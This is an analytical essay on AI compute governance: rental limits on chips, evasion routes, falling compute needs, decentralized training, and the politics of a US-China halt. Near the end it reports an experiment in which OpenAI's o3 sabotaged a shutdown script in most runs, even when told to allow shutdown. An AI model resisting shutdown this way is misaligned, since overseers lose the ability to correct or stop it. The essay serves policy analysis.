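12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

760 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 3.04 × 10^17 FLOP per second

3.04 × 10^17 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds = 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year

Nvidia's 2026 chips have on average about four times the computing power of an H100, so the limit is roughly 200 of the 2026 chips, or just under three of Nvidia's 72-chip systems.

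This limit is fairly strict for preserving an American lead, because a customer would need about 52 years to perform 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 760 H100s. It is also much stricter than the rule Nvidia had given data centres earlier in November, which required 51% of their business to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, that rule would have left up to 49,000 for Chinese customers, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about 59 days.

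The limit is too high to enforce a halt at 10^24 FLOP, the threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. A customer with 760 H100s could reach that in 38 days and exceed it more than ninefold in a year. To keep a customer below 10^24 FLOP for a year, the bureau would have to lower the limit to about 79 H100s, or 1.25 million TPP. Data centres would then have to check many more customers, including ordinary businesses and universities.

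### Ways around the rule

Customers can hide who is behind them. A Chinese developer might pay a Singaporean-owned company in Singapore to rent the chips under that company's name. The rule covers this arrangement, but the data centre has to discover it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warn that suppliers and operators may need to learn about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. Prosecutors in several American cases allege that smugglers used front companies in much the same way. But a rental continues from month to month. If investigators expose the front company after six months, the data centre can still cut off its access, whereas a smuggled server would already be in China.

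A developer could also rent a little from many places. A dozen unconnected data centres with 700 H100s each would each be below the limit but could together perform about 10^26 FLOP in a year. If the developer trained one model across all of them, they would arguably become linked data centres, but each operator would see only its own 700 chips and might not know about the others. Training over slow connections is inefficient, so the run would take longer. But a developer can use separate sites for separate experiments, which need no connection, and apply the results to a model it trains at home. Only an agency that collected rental records from every operator would be likely to notice the pattern.

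The rule does not cover chips made without American technology. These are mainly Huawei's, because the foreign direct product rule already covers chips from TSMC. A Malaysian cloud company could fill a data centre with Huawei's Ascend chips and rent them to anyone. This does not immediately threaten a halt, because Huawei cannot make enough chips for its customers in China, but it could if Chinese production grows as Epoch AI expects.

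Enforcement abroad may be the hardest problem. American officials cannot search a data centre in Thailand unless Thailand allows it. Washington can refuse to supply more chips, and a data centre that ignores the 90-day deadline risks "future export restrictions". This threat is serious for a company that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips, but weaker for one that already has all the chips it plans to buy. The bureau also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them or make it harder for them to get chips. Such penalties might persuade a government to cooperate, but they would also hurt American sales and relations with countries whose help Washington needs.

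Huang's argument that export controls strengthen Huawei also applies to limits on renting, as does the reply that Huawei is currently short of chips rather than customers. But a government that wants Chinese developers to keep using American chips can allow rentals and stop them later, which it cannot do with the H200s it has licensed for sale.

American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* makes a different objection, that limits on remote access would probably also hold back innovation in the United States. This is a reasonable concern about losing customers and the cost of vetting them. It has less force against a halt, which is meant to stop some kinds of AI development.

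### The Remote Access Security Act

A court might decide that the bureau has no power to regulate renting. WilmerHale points out that the rule reverses the department's earlier advice, and that the bureau had supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The bureau probably has a stronger legal case for setting conditions on the sale of new chips, since a sale abroad is plainly an export, than for telling a foreign company what services it may provide with chips it already owns.

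The bureau also says that part of the new policy has applied since 2023, because the words "for an entity" already covered renting if a Chinese company bought the chips, directly or indirectly, or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call its statements about past deals "contestable". If the bureau is right, Moonshot's alleged use of chips in Thailand may have involved a violation, depending on who bought them and how much of the data centre Moonshot used.

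The Remote Access Security Act would settle the question of authority by letting the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips through the internet or a cloud service. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* reports that the House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsor the Senate version, which was still a proposal in November. It will lapse unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

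The act could also close a gap inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, so it does not obviously cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the act is meant to bring some foreign use of American data centres under export law. But IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and recommends a broader definition.

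Political support for the rule is also uncertain. The bureau's announcement describes the rule as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that government agencies disagreed about issuing it. A later administration could withdraw the rule or grant most of the licences. The act would not prevent this, because it would give the department a power but not require the department to use it.

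### Checking American customers

The November rule does not restrain American developers, but the same customer checks could help a government stop them. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly train and run their models on rented chips, so their cloud providers already know roughly how much compute they use. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed "know your customer" rules for cloud companies. In *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024), The Asia Group expected that the department might update them by the end of that year. A halt would require rules that also covered domestic customers.

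Suppose the government wanted to stop any developer from performing 10^26 FLOP in a year. Each cloud company would report who its large customers are, who owns them, how many chips they use and for how many hours. An agency would then add up the computing used by each developer and its affiliates. If a developer rented 5,000 H100s from one company and 5,000 from another, each company would see only 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP a year, but the agency would see 1.26 × 10^26. It could then order both companies to reduce the developer's access before the developer reached the limit. Under a joint halt, Beijing could do the same with Chinese cloud companies, which are outside American jurisdiction.

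The government would probably need a new law, because renting chips in one American state to a company in another is not an export. Cloud companies would probably resist, because they would lose some of their largest customers. The method also works only when the developer rents its chips from another company. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no outside provider can report their use or close their accounts. The government would have to order these companies to stop, and send inspectors to check that they had.

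## How fast the compute needed for dangerous training falls

A limit of 760 rented H100s or 10^24 FLOP stays fixed until a government changes it, but the compute developers need for a given result keeps falling. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same compute to train. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the newer model scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. Epoch AI calculates from this comparison that the compute needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold each year.

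If the required compute falls by the same factor every year, then after t years it is:

required compute today ÷ (yearly factor)^t

A factor of three may sound modest, but over ten years it reduces the requirement about 59,000-fold.

### Where the savings come from

Better algorithms account for some of the reduction in compute. Until about 2018, many language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one word at a time. Today's models are transformers, which process many words at once. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured efficiency gains to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, counting the gains on a logarithmic scale at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it is trained on.

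The compute saving also depended on the size of the training run. A transformer needed about 6 times less compute than an LSTM at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP suggests a transformer would need over 20,000 times less, although the largest experiments used only 10^18. If this extrapolation is roughly right, a hidden project with few chips gains much less from methods like the transformer than a company with a huge data centre.

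Epoch AI thinks better data explains more of the progress than better algorithms do. Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter the pages, choose the mixture, and add text that other AI models have written for particular tasks. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold improvement each year would mean a millionfold difference in efficiency. The two models' designs are far too similar to account for that.

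Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, can save even more compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and took 3% of the compute, not counting what somebody else had already used to train the larger model. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability, but Epoch AI points out that it does not by itself take a developer beyond the best model available to copy.

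A developer can also download an open-weight model and train it further. Epoch AI lists an estimate that training the first reasoning models to work through a problem before answering improved their results on some science and mathematics tests as much as ten times the training compute would have. DeepSeek-R1, an open model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If someone found another method with the same tenfold effect, anyone with a copy of R1 could reach a level that would otherwise take 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and would need compute only for the further training.

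Governments cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Plan A would forbid big companies to train new open-weight models after 2030 but would not hunt for those already released. Astral Codex Ten predicted in 2026 that open models would match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos within 6 to 12 months if trends held. Anthropic has kept Mythos from the public because it could be dangerous, but anyone could download an open model with the same abilities. High training costs may end open releases before any law does. Recent open models cost over $100 million to train, and few companies would give away one that cost $10 billion.

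### Reaching a capability first, and reaching it again

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls faster once one developer has reached it. In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, distinguishes catch-up progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match what an existing model can do. Progress at the frontier is the extent to which better methods help the leading developers do something new. Unlike the leader, a follower can distil the leader's model, knows that the goal is possible, and may have read how the leader reached it.

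Catch-up is also easier to measure, because the measurement needs only release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute. Measuring the frontier rate requires estimating how good a model people could have built years ago with the methods of the time and as much compute as is used today. Nobody tried to build such a model.

The compute needed for dangerous training would fall at different rates under the two forms of chip control. Under withholding, the leading bloc would probably reach a dangerous capability first, and its rivals would then follow at the catch-up rate. Under a joint halt that began early enough, a secret project would have to be the first to reach that capability, with no stronger model to copy. A halt that began after somebody had trained a dangerous system would lose this advantage, especially if other people had used the system or stolen its weights.

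### The rival estimates

The usual estimate that the compute needed falls threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, which measured how well each model predicted text from two standard collections. They fitted a statistical model to separate the effect of bigger training runs from that of better methods. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a 2.8-fold fall each year.

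The estimate covers only the period before reasoning models, and only pre-training, the first and longest phase of training. It also assumes that all developers at a given date are equally skilled. Epoch AI, which employed several of the researchers, now calls this assumption clearly false and accepts that it could distort the result considerably in either direction.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

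capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They found k by comparing large and small models that Meta had trained in the same way, in three generations of its Llama family. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving in compute was:

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) = about 6

The estimate depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The oldest Llama generation gives a factor of 5, the next gives 4, and the newest gives 20. Including the uncertainty in each, the range is 1 to 50. The analysis excludes models known to be distilled, so the sixfold figure is closer to frontier progress than to catch-up, but developers do not always disclose distillation.

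Scher used a simpler method for 2023 to 2025. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines ten tests into one index. For each level of the index, Scher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it so far, and measured how fast that minimum fell. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year. A weighted average gave 57-fold, which Scher rounds to 60 in the title.

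The average is sensitive to extreme values, and the rate was only 2-fold at one level and about 30,000-fold at another. The 30,000-fold figure starts from Grok 3, an xAI model that used an enormous amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, and methods cannot have improved that much so quickly. After a critic objected to Grok 3 and one of the Llama models, Scher removed both, and the average fell to 44-fold while the median stayed at 16-fold.

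As a check, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, released seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth of the training compute and did better on the tests, which implies a fall of roughly 40-fold a year. However, it reasons at much greater length before answering, so some of the compute has moved from training to inference. Newer developers may also train specifically for the tests in the index. Scher's best guess, after considering other studies, was 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. The critic thought the method unreliable but still expected the compute needed to match a leading DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in a year.

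The newest estimate, Epoch AI's best guess, is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Unlike the 2024 figure, it includes the later phases of training. It is one researcher's judgement, and he says it might change for trivial reasons. Other recent estimates are lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites, alongside the 2024 figure, a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a threefold estimate based on the falling price of using AI models. The threefold estimate is for the cost of running a model, which may not fall at the same rate as the cost of training one.

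A threefold to sixfold fall in the compute needed seems the fairest estimate for a secret project early in a joint halt, though the halt itself might slow progress further. A 10- to 20-fold fall is more realistic for a rival copying a leader. The 60-fold figure depends too heavily on a few unusual models to be a basis for planning, but a cautious government could not dismiss it.

The table starts with a capability that needs 10^27 FLOP today.

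| Yearly fall | Source | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Years until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.9 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 10^26 | 10^25 | 3.0 |
| 16-fold | MIRI, median | 6.3 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 1.7 |

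A year-long training run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 79,000 H100s, and one of 10^24 FLOP takes about 79. If the compute needed for dangerous training fell from the first amount to the second, inspectors would have to look for about ten servers instead of a large industrial site.

If the compute needed falls 20-fold a year, which is Scher's best guess, MIRI's limit of 16 unmonitored H100-equivalents would have to drop below one chip within a year to give the same protection. These rates come from a few years of data, and nobody knows how far the requirement can fall.

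### Chips that escape the count

As the requirement falls, chips that inspectors could once ignore become important. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* applies the plan's 98.5% tracking target to China. If China has about two million H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies, up to 30,000 could be untracked. Those chips could perform 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP in a year. That is too little to train a system that requires 10^28 FLOP today, but it would be enough after about three years if the requirement falls threefold a year, or after 17 months if it falls tenfold a year. The plan's designers are unsure how large a secret project might become, and *Additional research for Plan A* says that many of them had different intuitions about it while they were writing.

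Older chips become useful too. In the plan reproduced in Daily AI News' *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, Krueger accepts that governments might have to include older technology for the plan to be robust, and that this gets harder the further back they go. Far more factories can make the kind of chip that was new in 2015 than can make an H100.

### Training over the internet

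A project can also combine chips in different places. This is difficult because the chips in a training run have to share their changes to the weights, which they do several times a second in an ordinary data centre, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates what would happen over a home internet connection that sends 60 million bits a second. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and each change takes 32 bits. The connection has to carry the changes in both directions:

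2 × 671 × 10^9 × 32 ÷ (60 × 10^6) = about 7 × 10^5 seconds, or 8 days

Training took about 235,000 such updates, so the communication alone would last some 5,000 years.

Researchers have found ways to reduce the traffic between sites. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains alone for up to 500 steps before it shares the result, which cuts the traffic by up to 500-fold. Sending 4 bits for each change instead of 32 cuts it another eightfold. Together they would reduce the 5,000 years to a little over one, if the savings multiplied fully and the model still learned properly. Both methods lose some information, and nobody has tested all the available methods together on a very large model. DiLoCo also gets worse as the number of sites grows. Splitting a run among eight sites is about equivalent to losing a third of the compute, and Epoch AI roughly projects a loss of five-sixths for 10,000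 sites.

By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the internet had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. These runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown fivefold. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in five to six years. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at its peak. A network that attracted as much investment as Bitcoin could reach 3 × 10^27. But Epoch AI doubts that organisers can gather enough chips, and concludes that internet training is unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

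That conclusion is less reassuring for a halt, because a dangerous run need not be as large as the biggest legal one. Templar, the largest network Epoch AI found, was running at an effective 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, fast enough to pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in 13 days. A project that recruits strangers over the internet is easy to find, though, and governments could prosecute its organisers. Many of the participants also use proper AI chips, which a registry would cover.

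A government that wanted to cheat would more likely link a few sites of its own. Suppose it hid eight sites with 10,000 H100s each, about the size at which satellite searches begin to work. Together they could perform 10^27 FLOP in a year, or effectively about 6.7 × 10^26 after the loss from splitting the run. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this use of several large clusters from volunteer training, and notes that both weaken a policy that relies on finding one big data centre. The largest companies could link sites on a far greater scale. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but each site would be conspicuous.

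### Phones, laptops and gaming computers

The largest uncounted supply of computing power is in people's phones and home computers. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. Astral Codex Ten argues that even the Chinese government could not enlist that many in secret, which seems right. These devices also have too little memory and too slow a connection to do nearly as much training as their raw speed suggests.

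Plan A treats growth in consumer hardware as the main risk here. Astral Codex Ten expects production to double by the mid-2030s at current growth. If production were on track to do so, governments might tax or cap it, or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they could not train AI, but nobody would need a licence for a laptop.

But better training methods could make consumer hardware dangerous long before its production doubled. If the required compute fell a thousandfold, the share of the world's devices needed would drop from between 5 and 10% to between 0.005 and 0.01%. With several billion phones and computers in the world, that is a few hundred thousand devices. Criminals have hijacked that many computers before. A thousandfold fall would take three years at the tenfold rate and a little over six at the threefold rate.

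Gaming computers would become a problem sooner than phones. A top graphics card has well over a tenth of an H100's processing power, so fewer than 800 could match the 79 H100s needed to perform 10^24 FLOP in a year, if their owner could connect them well enough. A strict halt would probably have to classify the best gaming cards as AI chips.

### The frontier moves up too

One could argue that cheap training is not so dangerous, because the leading developers benefit from the same methods and have far more compute, so defenders will have a much better model by the time a small group can build today's best one. A CNAS forecast describes such a world, in which only a few companies can afford to train frontier models while the cost of matching any given model falls about a thousandfold in five years.

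Suppose a leader trains with 10^27 FLOP and a rival cannot get beyond 10^26. The leader's compute grows fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI gives for frontier training, and both sides' methods improve sixfold. After two years the leader's advantage in compute has grown from 10-fold to 250-fold, so the controls are working if their aim is to preserve a lead.

During the same two years, however, the rival's 10^26 FLOP becomes as useful as 3.6 × 10^27 was at the start. If a dangerous system requires 10^28 FLOP by today's methods, the leader can train one after about eight months and the rival after about two years and seven months. The leader therefore has nearly two years to prepare for the rival's system, provided it survives its own. That could be enough if the danger is hacking, because the leader can use its AI to find and repair software flaws first. It may not help much against an engineered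 virus, because the attacker has to succeed only once and a vaccine takes months to reach everyone.

The lead may also be shorter than one would expect from these numbers, because the rival can distil the leader's model. Chinese models have lately been only months behind American ones, despite a much larger gap in compute.

In a joint halt, nobody is supposed to develop more capable models, so the defenders would have only the models they had when the halt began. Plan A partly avoids this problem by letting the monitored AI improve, but MIRI's agreement and Krueger's proposal would have to stop a secret project from reaching the dangerous level at all.

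Epoch AI points out that any fixed compute threshold will cover more and more models, so regulators will have to raise it or deal with a large number of developers. A government preserving a lead can raise the threshold, but one maintaining a halt has to lower it every year because the compute needed for dangerous training keeps falling.

### How long each control lasts

Each row of the next table gives the largest amount of training compute that could escape a control, and the columns give the years until that amount is enough to train a dangerous system. The figures assume that such a system requires 10^28 FLOP with today's methods, that the number of hidden chips stays constant, and that each cluster trains for a year at 40% of its top speed.

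| What escapes the control | FLOP | 3-fold | 6-fold | 10-fold | 16-fold | 60-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 760 H100s rented from one data centre | 9.6 × 10^24 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| A run at MIRI's limit | 10^24 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
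| MIRI's 16 unmonitored H100s | 2 × 10^23 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 2.6 |

If the danger begins at 10^27 FLOP instead, the figures fall by 2.1 years at the threefold rate, one year at the tenfold rate and about seven months at the 60-fold rate. The top row then drops below zero, which means the hidden cluster is already large enough.

The table has no row for export controls because all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 could together perform 1.1 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, which is enough for dangerous training at this danger level. Export controls would therefore work only as long as those chips remain divided among many owners. At the catch-up rate of tenfold a year, a Chinese company with a tenth of the chips would have enough compute after about a year, even if it never received another chip.

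Searching for hidden sites protects for the shortest time, because a large site can escape notice. Halving the size of the largest cluster that can hide adds about seven and a half months of protection if the compute needed falls threefold a year, but only three months if it falls 16-fold. Even if perfectly enforced, MIRI's chip limit would not protect for ten years at any of these rates unless governments also lowered it or slowed the research.

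### What a ban on research would have to achieve

The slowdown that a halt needs depends on how long it has to last and on the margin between the required compute and the largest amount a cheat could gather:

fastest tolerable yearly fall = margin^(1 ÷ years)

Suppose states want ten years, a dangerous system requires 10^28 FLOP, and inspectors can find every cluster larger than 10,000 H100s. The margin is about 79, so the required compute could fall by a factor of at most 79^(1/10), or about 1.5, a year. If it now falls threefold a year, a ban would have to slow progress to about two-fifths of its current speed. If it falls tenfold, the ban would have to slow progress to about a fifth. If inspectors could miss 100,000 chips, the limit would be only 1.2 a year. If they could find every cluster larger than 16 chips, it would be almost 3, so the ban would hardly have to slow threefold progress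 but would still have to halve the speed of tenfold progress.

A halt would slow algorithmic progress somewhat even without a research ban. In the forum discussion *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one participant argued that most efficiency gains would never have happened if computing power had stayed at the same price, because researchers find them by trial and error and need cheap experiments. Another thought that hardware limits would still fail eventually. Epoch AI mentions that a researcher who helped train GPT-4.5 has seen many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones. Researchers limited to small clusters would struggle to tell which of their ideas were useful. The evidence that transformers save more compute at larger scales also suggests that part of the measured progress came from using more chips, and would stop if chip use stopped growing.

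Data may be harder to restrict than algorithms. Epoch AI notes that AI capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. MIRI's whitelist of permitted techniques would have to cover data preparation as well as model design, and a project could collect good examples without discovering anything that looks like a new algorithm. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, so governments could see much of that business. A secret project would have less to spend, but it could use existing models to write the examples.

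A research ban would also have to cover AI systems that do research. Some people expect that once AI can do AI research, it will improve the methods, which will produce better AI, and progress will accelerate. Epoch AI's researcher thinks a shortage of computing power would probably prevent the most extreme version, but gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in a single year. That would cut a requirement of 10^28 FLOP to 10^23, which 16 H100s can perform in six months.

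## Whether states would agree to a halt and enforce it

Governments would have to impose a research ban or a chip limit that falls over time on their own companies, and keep it in place for years. Each government would have to prefer the deal to racing when it signs, and still prefer it later, even if its chances in a race have improved.

### When both sides can gain

An example with invented numbers shows when a deal is possible. Suppose the United States and China each value winning the race at 100, losing it at 0 and an AI catastrophe at −100. A deal that avoids the catastrophe is worth 100 in total, which they divide between them. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and Washington otherwise expects to win 80% of the time, racing is worth this much to Washington:

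0.9 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 62

If Beijing agrees that it has only a 20% chance of winning, racing is worth 8 out of 100 to Beijing and 62 to Washington, so both gain from any deal that gives Washington between 62 and 92. But Beijing may put its own chances at 60%, which makes racing worth 44 to it. The two governments then want at least 106 between them, so no division of the 100 satisfies both. Fear of catastrophe makes a deal easier because it lowers the value of racing. If both put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, Washington wants only 44 and Beijing 28, which together fit within the 100.

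Beijing may well expect to catch up with the United States. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A critic of the AI Futures Project, in the forum post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in areas including batteries, electricity and industrial robots. The critic doubts that a rising power would accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it does not expect.

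A deal can also become unattractive to one side after both have signed it. Suppose a deal gives Washington 70 and Beijing 30, and an American discovery then raises Washington's chance of winning to 95%. Racing is now worth 75.5 to Washington, more than the 70 it gets from the deal, so it has a reason to leave. Better inspections would not prevent this, because Washington could leave openly.

Leaving the deal becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says that developers might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much compute as before. He therefore proposes that, if the deal breaks down, governments destroy the data centres built since it began. This would remove much of the advantage of waiting for a good moment to leave, but it would not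 undo the research that Plan A requires companies to publish while the deal lasts.

### Plan A's odds and its critics

Governments probably won't adopt Plan A, according to the people who wrote it. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that they individually give it a 3 to 15% chance of happening, and that they estimate a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Rodriguez and Cox report a 5 to 20% chance of it happening, possibly higher because their figure covers Plan A "or something like it".

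If the chance of failure is 48%, the chance that governments adopt Plan A and it works for ten years is between about 1.6% and 8% on Friedman's figures, or up to about 10% on the higher ones. A 48% risk over ten years is about 6% a year. An agreement with the same yearly risk would have a 14% chance of lasting 30 years, which is a problem for a halt like MIRI's that might need to last decades. Plan A is presented as a recommendation, and low odds do not make a policy wrong, but they do make it unwise to plan as if it will happen.

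Friedman's main criticism is that both governments might fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sets the limits, who inspects sites linked to the military, and who gets the benefits. Plan A would give China access to American methods, time to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. Friedman thinks these are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a large American lead as containment. In the example, fear of catastrophe increases the total gain from a deal but does not determine how the two sides divide it.

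Friedman also doubts that understanding the danger would persuade Chinese leaders to accept the deal. They might understand it and still prefer weaker AI of their own to better AI that exposes their research and loosens the Communist Party's control. In the United States, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property, and the Senate has to approve formal treaties. Friedman says Plan A assumes that the American government can command industry as China's does, and that China is as open to auditors as America is.

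Kokotajlo replies partly by pointing to the Second World War. The United States and the Soviet Union were practically enemies before they became allies, yet their staffs worked together constantly during the war, even while Soviet spies were stealing atomic secrets. He imagines hundreds of American and Chinese officials in similar daily contact. The wartime alliance shows that rivals can cooperate closely without trust, but the two countries had a common enemy whose armies everyone could see, whereas an AI catastrophe may not be visible until it is too late.

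He also thinks Americans have reasons to want a deal that they did not have with nuclear weapons. Powerful AI might turn on its owners or help a president become a dictator at home, and nuclear weapons could do neither. A government that fears its own laboratories loses less by slowing them down, which is a reply to Friedman's claim that Washington would refuse to share.

Other countries could block a deal even if the United States and China wanted one. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the cloud companies all have their own interests, and would ask for technology, exemptions or security guarantees in return for cooperation. The Dutch objections to the MATCH Act support his point.

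A deal also needs rules for settling disputes. In *AI 2040*, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. Chinese regulators consider this safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other by telephone until Xi agrees to a joint ban. The critic objects that no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing what steps would come between a disagreement and the destruction of its data centres. Such rules may be hard to write, because two members cannot outvote each other and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

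A member of the AI Futures Project answered that the group had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design, but that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present situation. That may be true, but it doesn't give a government a reason to sign. A complete halt would need fewer such decisions than Plan A, because a disagreement about a new technique would leave the ban in place.

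### Whether arms control fits AI

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that no agreement of this kind can work. The paper comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. Arms control works by counting weapons and capping their number, but the same AI model can write a legal brief, draft fraudulent emails and help design a protein, and an inspector would find the same equipment each time. They say that hours of chip use, model weights, engineers and electricity cannot be inspected or capped either. According to their note, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote most of the section containing this argument, and they edited it.

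Dodge and Hochberg are right that counting chips doesn't show what people do with a finished model. But a halt limits training, and inspectors can count the chips in any building they know about. Dodge and Hochberg themselves call hardware the most visible of the chokepoints and want Washington to deny it to China.

Their stronger argument is that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record on nuclear agreements. The German case supports a narrower conclusion, because the other powers knew about the violations but lacked the will to respond. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay promoting a code of conduct for leaders, makes a similar point about Plan A. Somebody has to decide whether missing chips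 are a bookkeeping error or a secret project, and a government that wants to avoid a crisis has a reason to choose the harmless explanation.

The AI Futures Project estimates that, in its scenario, a secret Chinese project would have less than a 10% chance of success, and argues that Beijing would therefore not try. One reader replied that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so Beijing would gain by signing and cheating even if the secret project failed. This is plausible as long as China is behind, because a limit on both countries holds back the leader more. But Beijing would also slow its own law-abiding companies, and would lose the deal if it were caught.

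In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, someone who appears to be one of the plan's authors says a secret project would lag because even a competent one would have about 30 times less compute than the leading laboratories had before the deal. If better methods cut the required compute threefold a year, they would make up that shortage in about three years, or in about 18 months if they cut it tenfold a year. By then the legal projects would also have advanced under Plan A, though not under a complete halt.

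Plan A predicts that cheating will get harder later. According to the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, reliable lie detectors appear in the scenario in the late 2030s, after which an official who refused a test would need an excuse. An agreement made this decade could not depend on such tests.

Dodge and Hochberg argue that the United States should develop AI as fast as it can and deny chips and tools to China without seeking its cooperation. They cite estimates that the chokepoints will lose half their power in five to ten years. At that rate, between a quarter and a half would remain after ten years. They also cite a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when told to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to control the spread of advanced AI, but it is at least as good a reason to worry about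 the American projects that their policy would speed up.

### Controls as an offer or as containment

Export controls could help a joint halt by giving the United States something to trade. Friedman lists conditional relief from the controls among modest steps worth trying, along with limited inspections and notice of large projects. China would get chips or tools in exchange for giving the United States access to declared data centres.

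The side that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal, as the AI Futures Project member told the critic. Tight chip controls might therefore make Beijing more willing to negotiate, but they would also widen the American lead and give Washington less reason to stop. A deal is probably easiest to reach when both sides are unsure who would win and neither is too optimistic about its chances.

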